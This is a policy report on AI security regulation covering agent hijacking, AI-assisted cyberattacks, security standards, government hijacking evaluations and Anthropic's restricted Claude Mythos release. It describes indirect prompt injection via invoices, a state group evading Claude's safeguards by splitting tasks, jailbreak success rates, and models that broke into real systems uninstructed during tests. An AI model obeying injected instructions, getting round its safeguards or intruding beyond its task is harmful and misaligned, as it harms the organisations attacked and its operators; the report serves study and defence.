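# Government action on the security of AI systems and what it means for cybersecurity regulation

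## Two security problems and the tools governments have

Governments care about the security of artificial intelligence (AI) for two reasons. AI systems are software that attackers can steal, tamper with or turn against their owners. They can also find flaws in other software, so whoever runs a capable one can use it to break into a bank, a hospital or a ministry. Since 2023, and much faster in 2025 and 2026, officials in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have published advice, made agreements with AI companies, given orders to their own agencies and passed laws on both problems. They took most of their methods from ordinary cybersecurity regulation, which regulators had used for decades to deal with software flaws, breach notices and audits before anyone applied it to frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time.

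A few public bodies do most of this work. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends the networks of federal civilian agencies and advises everyone else. The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign intelligence and protects national security systems, so it has reasons both to exploit software flaws and to get them fixed. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes technical standards. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, later CAISSI) tests AI models and develops standards for them. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models, while its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, advises the country on cyber defence. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models under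 the EU's AI Act.

### Attacks on AI systems and attacks with them

Securing an AI system means protecting the model, its weights, its data and the software around it from theft, tampering and misuse. The weights are the numbers, produced by training, that determine how the model responds. They are stored in files, so a thief who copies those files can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

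An attacker can hijack an AI system without stealing anything. Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a model that can act through other software, to process incoming invoices. An attacker sends an invoice containing a hidden instruction to change a supplier's bank details. The agent reads the invoice and the instruction as one stream of text, and it may carry out the instruction. Specialists call this agent hijacking, or indirect prompt injection. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public warning of 5 December, describes hidden prompts of this kind in emails, vendor invoices and customer tickets. The bureau wants companies to build any tool that reads outside material so that it needs a person's approval to make payments, modify records or change settings.

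AI cyber capability is a model's ability to find, exploit or fix flaws in software and networks. It raises a different problem because the victim of an attack need not own any AI. Just Security, a law and policy journal, describes a case disclosed by the AI company Anthropic, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. People built and supervised the attack framework, while Claude did about 80 to 90 percent of the work. A handful of the intrusions succeeded.

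The same case shows why the two problems are hard to separate in practice. The group got past Claude's safety features by splitting the operation into small tasks and pretending that the model was helping to fix vulnerabilities. This failure to protect one AI system against misuse gave the group the means to attack thirty other organisations. Still, AI developers and the firms that deploy their models are responsible for guarding model weights and resisting hijackers, while everyone who runs a computer network is responsible for defending it against AI-assisted intrusion.

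A model can also break into other systems when nobody has asked it to. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that this happened to four developers in the summer of 2026, when models made by OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic got into real systems while undergoing security tests. The best-known case is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most of the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. Existing law fits these events badly because legislators had no reason to consider a developer whose test reached outside systems. Computer-crime statutes are aimed at people who mean to break in, and breach-notification rules generally require the organisation that suffered the breach to report it.

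### From the discovery of a flaw to an installed fix

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. The finder may be a researcher, a criminal, an employee of the maker or, increasingly, an AI model. A finder who means well reports the flaw to the maker with enough detail for its engineers to reproduce it. The engineers check that the report is real and not a duplicate, judge how serious the flaw is, write a fix, test that the fix breaks nothing else and release it as an update. Every organisation that runs the product then has to install the update before its users are protected. Installing it can mean testing it on a copy of the organisation's own systems and taking a service offline for a night.

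Under the custom of coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a person who finds a software flaw reports it privately to the maker and publishes the details only after a fix exists or an agreed period, often 90 days, has passed. Secrecy keeps the details from attackers, and the deadline exists because makers have sometimes failed to act on reports. A flaw that has no fix yet is called a zero-day because the maker has had zero days to deal with it. Even after a fix is released, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program, work out what changed and attack users who have not updated.

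AI has sped up the early steps of this chain, finding and fixing vulnerabilities, much more than the last step, installing the patches. Martin's *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reports figures that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, gave on 3 November. Large technology providers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and the project behind the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand in the month before. Horne credited AI with speeding up both the finding and the fixing. But the patches still have to be installed, and how quickly that happens depends on staffing, maintenance windows and equipment so old that people are afraid to alter it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI is assisting cyberattacks* cites the newspaper The Hill, which describes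 attackers scanning thousands of systems at once for the same exposed technology while defenders repair one device at a time. Because of a similar worry, Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 to selected users, mostly defenders.

The same figures can be read more hopefully, since attackers can no longer exploit a patched flaw on systems where the patch is installed. In September, Martin noted that record patching had not yet brought a comparable rise in attacks, and officials still saw no matching rise in exploitation when Horne gave his speech. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, nevertheless expected attackers to gain more than defenders in the short term. Attackers can run automated tools on other people's networks without worrying about what they break. Defenders who run such tools on their own networks may cause the outages they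 are trying to prevent, and Chismon did not think autonomous defensive systems were mature enough to rely on.

Incident reports are a separate channel from vulnerability reports, although people often confuse the two. A vulnerability report describes a flaw that may never have been exploited, and it normally goes to the maker. An incident report goes to an authority after harm, a breach or a loss of control has occurred. Some schemes also cover near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Incident reports are valuable because an agency that combines fifty of them can recognise a campaign where a single victim would see only odd traffic. The FBI drew on victims' reports and its own investigations for its December advice on how to recognise one attack tool. The main argument for making reports compulsory is that victims have reasons to keep quiet, including concerns about lawsuits,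 customers and the share price.

### The tools, from weakest to strongest

Guidance is the weakest tool. An agency publishes advice that anyone may ignore, though an insurer or a judge may later ask why they did. Its big advantage is speed, because officials can publish within days of seeing a new kind of attack, without waiting for a legislature to vote.

In a voluntary agreement, named companies publicly make specific commitments, and journalists and legislators can judge them against those commitments. There is usually no penalty for breaking one, and the agreement doesn't apply to companies that never signed it.

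With a procurement condition, the government acts as a customer and buys only from suppliers that meet its security terms. The strength of this tool depends on how much the supplier needs the sale. Grants work in the same way. In 2023 President Biden told agencies that fund life-sciences research to require, as a condition of funding, that laboratories buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow a screening framework. No law required the suppliers to screen, but those that refused stood to lose their federally funded customers.

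CISA can issue a binding operational directive requiring federal civilian agencies to fix a given flaw by a given date. Private companies don't have to comply, but they can treat the directive as a sign of which flaws are urgent.

Statutes with penalties reach furthest. A legislature can bind private companies that would rather not take part, give a regulator the power to demand documents, and set fines. Legislation is also the slowest route, and a statute that defines its subject by current technology may fit poorly a year later. Statutes do offer stability, because a new government cannot revoke one with a signature alone.

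A US executive order can operate at almost any of these steps. The president can always direct executive agencies, but can impose duties on private companies only where Congress has already granted the power. The first large US measure on AI security depended on this point.

### American policy from 2023 to January 2025

Government action began with voluntary commitments, which seven leading AI companies made to the White House in July 2023. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), they agreed to internal and external red teaming, including for cyber risks, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the measures against theft. Companies were to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, give access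 only to staff whose jobs required it, run a programme to detect insider threats and keep the weights in a suitably secure environment. They also agreed to give outsiders an incentive to find and report flaws, on the reasoning that weaknesses would remain even after thorough red teaming. By the end of 2023, 15 companies had signed, and Apple joined in July 2024.

Biden made part of this mandatory on 30 October 2023. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) used the Defense Production Act, a statute on industry and national defence, to require reports from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model". The definition covered large, general models that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by making weapons of mass destruction easier for non-experts to build, enabling powerful cyber operations through automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities, or evading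 human control through deception. A model met the definition even if the version users saw had safeguards.

The order required companies to report how they protected the training process, who held the model weights and how those holders guarded them, and what red teaming had found. Until NIST wrote its testing guidance, the red-teaming results had to cover, among other things, whether a model could find software vulnerabilities, develop exploits or replicate itself. This one reporting duty covered theft, misuse and models acting on their own. But the reporting section set no minimum level of protection for weights and gave no official the power to hold back a release.

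Dangerous capability is hard to measure in advance, so the order used computing power as a stand-in until the Commerce Department could define something better. The reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also applied to owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second, which at full speed would reach the model threshold in about eleven and a half days. This measure is useful because regulators can count operations before training ends. But operations are only a rough guide to how well a model hacks, and a smaller model with good tools could hack well and still fall below the threshold.

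Other parts of the order dealt with defence. Biden instructed the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security to test AI for finding and fixing flaws in government software. He also told officials to add AI security guidance to the guidelines for critical infrastructure, then take steps towards making suitable parts of them mandatory. The plan was to move from the weakest tool to one of the strongest. After nine months, the White House announced that agencies had finished every task due by then. The two departments had reported on their trials, NIST had published its frameworks on generative AI risk and secure development, and the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, had released draft guidelines on misuse for comment.

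President Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, ending the reporting duty after less than fifteen months. He notified Congress in a letter dated 17 March (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025).

### The attacks of autumn 2026

Automated hacking was largely a forecast when Biden signed the order, but on 24 November 2026 the NCSC described it as already happening. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a post by Chismon and two colleagues, concerns "agentic offensive frameworks", software originally designed for authorised security testing that lets AI agents run an intrusion. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026), the agency had observed a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors since September. The framework receiving most attention was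 Artex, which attackers reportedly used in October to compromise the European Commission.

The NCSC explains that the frameworks work faster than human attackers who lack such tools, search more exhaustively, adjust immediately after a failure and cost little to run at scale. The agency found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and it judged that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. In its examples, a forgotten key or an unprotected API (an interface through which programs exchange data) might once have gone unnoticed for years, but an agent can find either within minutes.

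This helps reconcile the November report with the earlier statements that exploitation had not risen along with patching. The NCSC was describing attacks through familiar weaknesses, many of them caused by careless security practices, whereas the record patch counts concern newly found flaws in products. Faster patching does not stop an attacker from using a leaked password. Stricter testing of frontier models would also do little against these particular attackers, since the NCSC attributes their low costs largely to cheap open models, which anyone can download and run, and to illegal resellers of access to commercial ones.

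The agency published no count, and it partly concedes that its view of the problem is biased. Today's frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, but that may change if their makers come to value stealth. A quiet AI-assisted intrusion could be mistaken for a human one and not be counted. Private evidence points the same way, but it is uneven and comes from companies that sell protection against these attacks. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, found that security companies have also observed the trend. According to Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, some firms have turned clients away for lack of capacity, although others in the industry do not recognise this picture.

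"Not novel" also describes what ordinary attackers did in the autumn, and does not indicate the limit of what the best models can do. On 1 December the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test AISI had built, which had no planted flaw. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC advised them to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours.

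The FBI then warned on 5 December that attackers had run AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against organisations worldwide in several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. The warning uses "super intelligence" for AI because an executive order directs agencies to do so. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) notes that the FBI did not name the victims or the attackers. However, CISA had said earlier that week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators.

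The FBI says these attacks rapidly chain together several minor misconfigurations until the attacker has administrative control. An organisation that fixes the most severe flaws first can therefore leave the whole route open, because none of the flaws along it ranks high. The FBI recommends closing the paths that lead to critical systems first, replacing permanent machine credentials with short-lived ones, and letting software cut off a compromised account immediately, with a human review afterwards.

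## Technical standards for protecting AI systems

The FBI wrote its December advice for organisations facing one wave of attacks. Technical standards take longer to develop and apply more generally. They list what anyone who builds or runs an AI system should do, from the decision to build it until the owner switches it off. A British list is the most advanced of the official ones written specifically for AI security.

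### The British code and the European standard

The UK government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025. The code groups 13 principles by stage of a system's life: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. In the numbered provisions under each principle, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The code is voluntary, so the requirements bind only organisations that want to truthfully claim they follow it. It builds on guidelines that the NCSC published in November 2023 and 19 international partners endorsed. In a 2024 consultation, 80 percent of respondents supported the government's plan.

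Duties under the code depend on a company's role. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators embed one in their own infrastructure, and data custodians keep the data intact and control who may use it. One company can hold several roles. The code probably doesn't cover firms that only resell models or academics whose systems will never be used outside the laboratory.

The government always intended the code to become an international standard, and it submitted the text to ETSI, a European standards organisation. ETSI published a technical specification in April 2025 and adopted a full European standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) keeps the 13 principles and nearly all of the British wording. The main change was its wider reach, as national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to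 adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

A standard does not become law when a national standards body adopts it. Estonia's standards body adopted this one with effect from 31 December 2025, and its catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), does not link it to any EU directive or regulation. The AI Act's cybersecurity duties are separate from the standard. The UK government promised to update its code to match the European text, but its page for the code, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), showed no change as of May 2026.

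### NIST's unfinished drafts

NIST has been working on two American counterparts but has finished neither. The Cyber AI Profile applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general scheme for organising an institution's security work, to AI. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) released a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. The profile covers three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI. The European standard covers only the first. NIST held three online working sessions on the draft in April and May 2026. It has since renamed the document the *Cyber SI Profile*, because of the executive order on "super intelligence", and still lists its status as "Reviewing Comments".

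The other project builds on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, which federal agencies use for their own systems. The catalogue covers areas such as user accounts, logs and backups. An overlay selects the controls that matter for one kind of system and adjusts them. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS)* proposes five overlays: for generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers.

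NIST issued a concept paper for its AI security overlays in August 2025 and aimed to release the first public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began that October. By October 2026, it had published only an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI. Organisations that run agents, where hijacking does the most damage, still have no overlay to use. Even the finished overlays will be optional for private companies, which may adopt "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as they like.

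### A payment assistant, step by step

Suppose a manufacturer buys access to a language model and sets it up as an assistant connected to its supplier invoice mailbox and its bank's payment interface. The assistant reads each invoice, matches it to an order and pays it. Under ETSI's definitions, the manufacturer is both a system operator and a developer, because it has adapted a model into a new system. The company that made the model is also a developer.

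Before building anything, the manufacturer has to write down what the assistant is for, what the security risks are and how it will deal with them. It must also keep an inventory of its assets and the connections between them. The assets include the model, the system prompt (standing instructions that shape the model's behaviour), the mailbox, the supplier records and the payment interface. The connections matter more than the individual assets in this case because they link a mailbox that anyone can email to an interface that pays out money. The manufacturer also needs to carry out a risk assessment and due diligence on the model it has bought. If the model's documentation is poor, the manufacturer has to be able to justify its choice in writing.

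A threat model is an analysis of who might attack a system and how. ETSI gives three examples of AI-specific attacks that a threat model should cover. In data poisoning, an attacker plants malicious material in the training data. In model inversion, the attacker works out sensitive training data from a model's outputs, and in membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular record was in that data. The main danger to a payment assistant is indirect prompt injection, such as an instruction hidden in an invoice. The standard's introduction mentions this attack, and other provisions call for systems that withstand malicious input, but a company whose threat model covered only the three examples would miss it. The manufacturer also has to revisit its analysis when it changes a setting, for instance when it first lets the assistant open attachments.

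Most of the protection comes from limiting the assistant's access. It may have only the permissions on other systems that its function requires, and the manufacturer must assess the risk of each. On a strict reading, the assistant could read the invoice mailbox but no other mail, and could prepare payments only to accounts already on the supplier list. Changes to bank details would go through a separate process that doesn't use AI.

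A looser reading is also possible, because the manufacturer decides what the function is. If it defines the function as paying invoices with no human involved, the function requires the power to send money. The standard does little to prevent this. It recommends that designers make human oversight possible, but only companies that have chosen oversight as one of their controls must build technical measures to make it effective. The FBI's December advice on human approval for payments is stricter.

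The manufacturer must test the assistant before deployment, with support from the model's maker, and must re-run evaluations on a released model instead of relying on the maker's scores. Using independent testers and retesting after a major update are only recommended. Making retesting optional is a weakness because a new version of the model may respond quite differently to the same malicious email.

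Once the assistant is running, the manufacturer must log what the assistant and its users do. A useful log would connect every payment to the email that prompted it. However, analysing the logs is only recommended, so a company could comply even if nobody read them until after money had been lost.

The manufacturer must also publish a clear policy on how outsiders, such as a researcher who finds a way to mislead the assistant, can report flaws. ETSI sets no deadline for a fix. The manufacturer may be unable to fix a flaw if it lies in another company's model, but it can reduce the assistant's permissions in the meantime. The model's maker must tell the manufacturer about any threat it cannot resolve, and the manufacturer must then warn its accounts staff. Both companies need an incident plan and a recovery plan that they have tested.

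The manufacturer must securely delete the relevant data and configuration details when it retires the assistant. The provision does not mention credentials, but the manufacturer should also delete the payment key, because attackers' agents find forgotten keys quickly.

### Government tests of hijacking

The testing step is harder than it sounds. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the American centre now called CAISI, describes an experiment using AgentDojo, a test framework from researchers at ETH Zurich. AgentDojo simulates four settings: an office workspace, travel booking, the messaging service Slack, and banking. In each trial, an agent working on a legitimate task encounters data containing a malicious instruction. The hijack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task. The agent ran on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet,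 then one of the models most resistant to hijacking.

The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time. Testers from CAISI and Britain's AISI then designed new attacks for this model using some of the workspace tasks, and tried them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests that an attacker does not need to know much about the target system. The 11 percent rate therefore mostly reflected the model's resistance to attacks already in circulation. A manufacturer that got a reassuring score on a standard test could wrongly conclude that its system would also resist new attacks.

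CAISI also tested repeated attacks, using five malicious tasks that ranged from sending a harmless email to downloading and running a hostile program. The average success rate rose from 57 percent on a single attempt to 80 percent after 25 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 57 percent chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded, so the agent must have resisted some attacks much more consistently than others. Averages hide such differences, and CAISI recommends reporting each task separately, because a rare theft of a user's files can matter more than a frequent harmless email. Making 25 attempts is realistic against the payment assistant, since sending 25 invoices takes almost no effort.

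Tests can also help buyers choose between models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those on US frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details. NIST also tested jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a model ignores its safety training. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the US models.

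These are large gaps, but the announcement omits the underlying rates, which a buyer would want to know. "Twelve times" could mean 12 percent against 1 percent or 60 percent against 5 percent, and the two would call for different precautions. The testers ran the models from downloaded weights, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so the DeepSeek results don't reflect any filters that a hosting company might add. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department houses the centre, also put the results to political use, declaring that "American AI dominates".

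CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from early 2026, describes a public competition hosted by the security company Gray Swan. CAISI, AISI and several AI companies helped to analyse the results. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 frontier models, and they succeeded at least once against every model. One success in many thousands of attempts is a low bar, and the models differed sharply in how often attacks succeeded. More capable models were not reliably safer. Attacks that worked on more robust models tended to work on less robust ones too, but the reverse was rare, so an attacker who defeats a robust model gets a method that is likely to work on many others.

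CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, contains the centre's newest hijacking results. GLM-5.2 is a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. In a simulated office, the testers tried four malicious tasks, delivered through emails, calendar events and documents. For each model, they picked the best of 31 publicly known attacks on one set of scenarios, then measured that attack's success rate on another set. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

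The testers then used an automated system that searches for attacks suited to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other downloadable models they tested, but not as long as the closed American ones. This test covered only one malicious task and one attack route, and CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than the other downloadable models. Still, the result shows that a Chinese or downloadable model need not be as easy to hijack as DeepSeek's models were in 2025.

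A model that resists hijacking may not resist misuse. GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks that involved developing working exploits. A company might reasonably judge it fairly safe for handling email, but a criminal could use the same model to attack that company's servers. The criminal would not need a jailbreak, because people who run a downloaded model can remove its refusals.

### How voluntary standards become obligations

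ETSI's standard is not legally binding, but customers may require a company to follow it. Anyone who follows the standard must carry out due diligence when hiring an outside provider, and should make sure that the provider follows it too. The standard also recommends that contracts with cloud companies support compliance, and that contracts with users set out what help they will get after an incident. If a bank adopts these terms, its software suppliers have to accept them or lose the sale. A supplier that signs can then breach its contract by failing to keep a log or test a recovery plan.

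Governments, as customers, can also require suppliers to meet security standards. NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls, is voluntary for most private companies. But US information-security law requires federal agencies to apply it, and cloud companies that want their business must meet a selection of its controls. The delay in finishing NIST's AI overlays matters because, once they are finished, agencies could write them into their purchasing terms, which could bind many AI suppliers without new legislation.

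Insurers can indirectly influence whether companies follow technical standards. An insurer can ask whether an applicant follows a named standard, charge more if it doesn't, and contest a later claim if the applicant falsely said it did. This works best for things that are easy to check, such as whether the company has published a disclosure policy, and less well for the quality of a threat model.

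The courts are the least certain route. In a negligence suit, the judge must decide whether the defendant took reasonable care, and the claimant's expert can cite a published standard. If the manufacturer's assistant paid a customer's refund to a thief and there was no log of why, the customer's lawyer could note that a European standard had called for one since 2025. Following a standard helps a defendant but does not guarantee a win. In a 1932 American case about tugs that lost their barges in a storm, an appeals court held the tugs' owners liable for not carrying working radios, although most of the industry did without them.

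Loose wording makes the standards harder to enforce by any of these routes. ETSI lets operators choose controls "in line with their corporate risk tolerance" and asks for "proportionate" protection of confidential model weights. A customer or judge will struggle to establish that a company has broken a rule when the company decides how strict that rule is. The clearest provisions, such as those on asset lists, logs and disclosure policies, are likely to become enforceable first, and they are also the closest to ordinary cybersecurity.

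### Whether ordinary cybersecurity rules are enough

That overlap supports the objection that organisations already have security rules, many do not follow them, and a separate AI standard adds paperwork. There is respectable evidence for this view. When CAISI asked for advice on agent security in early 2026, Egan and Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, replied that many of the underlying questions "are not new". CAISI itself calls hijacking the latest form of an age-old problem, in which systems fail to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses that attackers exploited in the autumn. The best protection for the payment assistant is to give it as few permissions as possible, which security engineers have done with people and programs for decades.

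An older version of this problem, SQL injection, has a fix. Attackers typed database commands into website forms, and badly written sites ran them. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Sites that still have the flaw can be repaired in an afternoon. Current AI agents generally have no such separation. Developers can train a model to resist known attacks and add filters, but the jump in attack success from 11 to 81 percent in CAISI's experiment shows that these measures may offer little protection against an attacker who adapts.

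ETSI's standard requires developers to supply patches only "where possible", and to have contingency plans for cases where they cannot. It also warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls their owners apply. Ordinary patch management is poorly suited to a flaw that cannot be patched. It counts known flaws and sets deadlines for fixing them, so hijacking would stay on the list for as long as the company used the assistant.

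The sceptics are largely right about the remedies, but they are wrong about when the work is finished. The manufacturer could install every available update, pass last year's hijacking test and still lose money to one well-written invoice. If the assistant could only draft payments, and only to known suppliers, the same invoice would result in a bogus draft that a clerk could delete.

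## Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer its new model, Claude Mythos, to the public because it was so good at breaking into software. No American law required this, and even the reporting duty introduced under President Biden had ended the year before.

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and a programme that gave selected organisations access to the model for defensive work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, all American, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It expected models this capable to spread soon, possibly to people with no interest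 in deploying them safely, and wanted to give defenders a head start.

### How Anthropic tested the model

Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to hack. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the model's hacking skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The model solved most of the researchers' existing tests, and a model may remember the answers to tests built on known flaws, so the researchers asked it to find flaws that nobody had reported.

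Anthropic's researchers placed a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet. Claude Mythos first ranked the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely each was to contain a flaw, with files that process data from the internet near the top. Many copies of the model then worked in parallel on different files. Each copy read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to check. If it found one, it wrote a report with a demonstration. Another copy then assessed whether the flaw was real and serious.

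Most of the flaws the researchers describe are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. Standard tools catch such errors as they happen, so a flaw invented by a model can't easily be mistaken for a real one. This makes the results fairly trustworthy, but they are weaker evidence about other kinds of flaw, such as a website that shows one customer another's records.

Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws that it rated high or critical, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic was more worried about the model's ability to exploit them. In one experiment, researchers gave it flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine and asked for working exploits. It succeeded 181 times, while Anthropic's previous best model had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop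 exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives this skill as one of the main reasons for the restricted release.

Observers disagree about whether Anthropic exaggerated Mythos's abilities. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project a "fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. The research group Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks and concluded that the model was a major advance in developing exploits. Both could be right, because finding flaws and exploiting them are different abilities. If so, Schneier's criticism doesn't undermine Anthropic's stronger reason for caution, which is Mythos's ability to develop exploits.

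### The British evaluation

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One is capture-the-flag, in which a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time.

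These tasks test one skill at a time, whereas a real intrusion takes dozens of steps across several machines. AISI had therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, and results were still improving at the cap.

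The model failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial site. It got stuck in the office systems, so the failure reveals little about its skill with industrial equipment. The model later solved both networks, according to an Anthropic update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026).

Real networks are often harder targets than AISI's test networks, which had no defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The results support Anthropic's claim of a large jump in ability, but they do not confirm the thousands of flaws it reported in real software, because AISI did not examine them.

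### From a suspected flaw to a published one

Suspected flaws that the model finds in software go onto a list, and Anthropic passes some of them to one of six outside security firms. The firm's staff reproduce the problem, decide whether it is real and rate its severity. The program's maintainers, who are often volunteers, then receive a private report. Anthropic publishes flaws reported in 2026 after the customary 90 days, or about 45 days after a fix if that is sooner.

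One of the flaws the model found was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used in firewalls. The flaw had gone unnoticed through 27 years of human review, and it let anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine crash it remotely. The researchers ran the model on OpenBSD's code about a thousand times, at a total cost of under $20,000. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. Anthropic told the maintainers, who released a patch, and Anthropic published a technical explanation on 7 April.

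Outsiders have had to wait for details of most of the other flaws. Anthropic has partly addressed this with a public ledger of hashes, which are short codes computed from documents. Any change to a document produces a different hash. Anthropic publishes a report's hash first and the details later, so anyone can check that the company hasn't changed the report in between. The hash doesn't show whether the flaw is real or serious.

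Anthropic also publishes running totals. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, records the figures for 22 May. Patrick Garrity (2026) examined the totals again in September for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Anthropic's latest dashboard (2026), dated 2 November, includes flaws found by other Claude models.

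| Date in 2026 | Suspected flaws in open-source software | Reported to maintainers | Known to be patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Thousands | No total published | Under 1% of suspected flaws |
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| September | 26,153 | About 2,560 | 421 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 |

In May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 most serious flaws Anthropic had reported, and Anthropic could fairly explain that most of its 90-day deadlines had not yet arrived. That explanation was less convincing by November. Even if all 629 patches had gone to flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of those flaws would still have had no known fix more than five months later. The true backlog is probably smaller, because some reports were false alarms and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, but it is still large. Some overloaded maintainers have asked Anthropic to send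 reports more slowly.

The severity ratings also look less accurate than they did at launch. In April, Anthropic's contractors had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's rating on 89 percent of them. By 22 May, reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical. About 91 percent were real, but only 62 percent deserved a high or critical rating. Garrity compared flaws that both the model and the maintainers had rated, and found that the model put 91.5 percent of them in the top two categories, while the maintainers put 51.3 percent there. He also cites Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl. Stenberg's team received five findings. One was a confirmed vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms.

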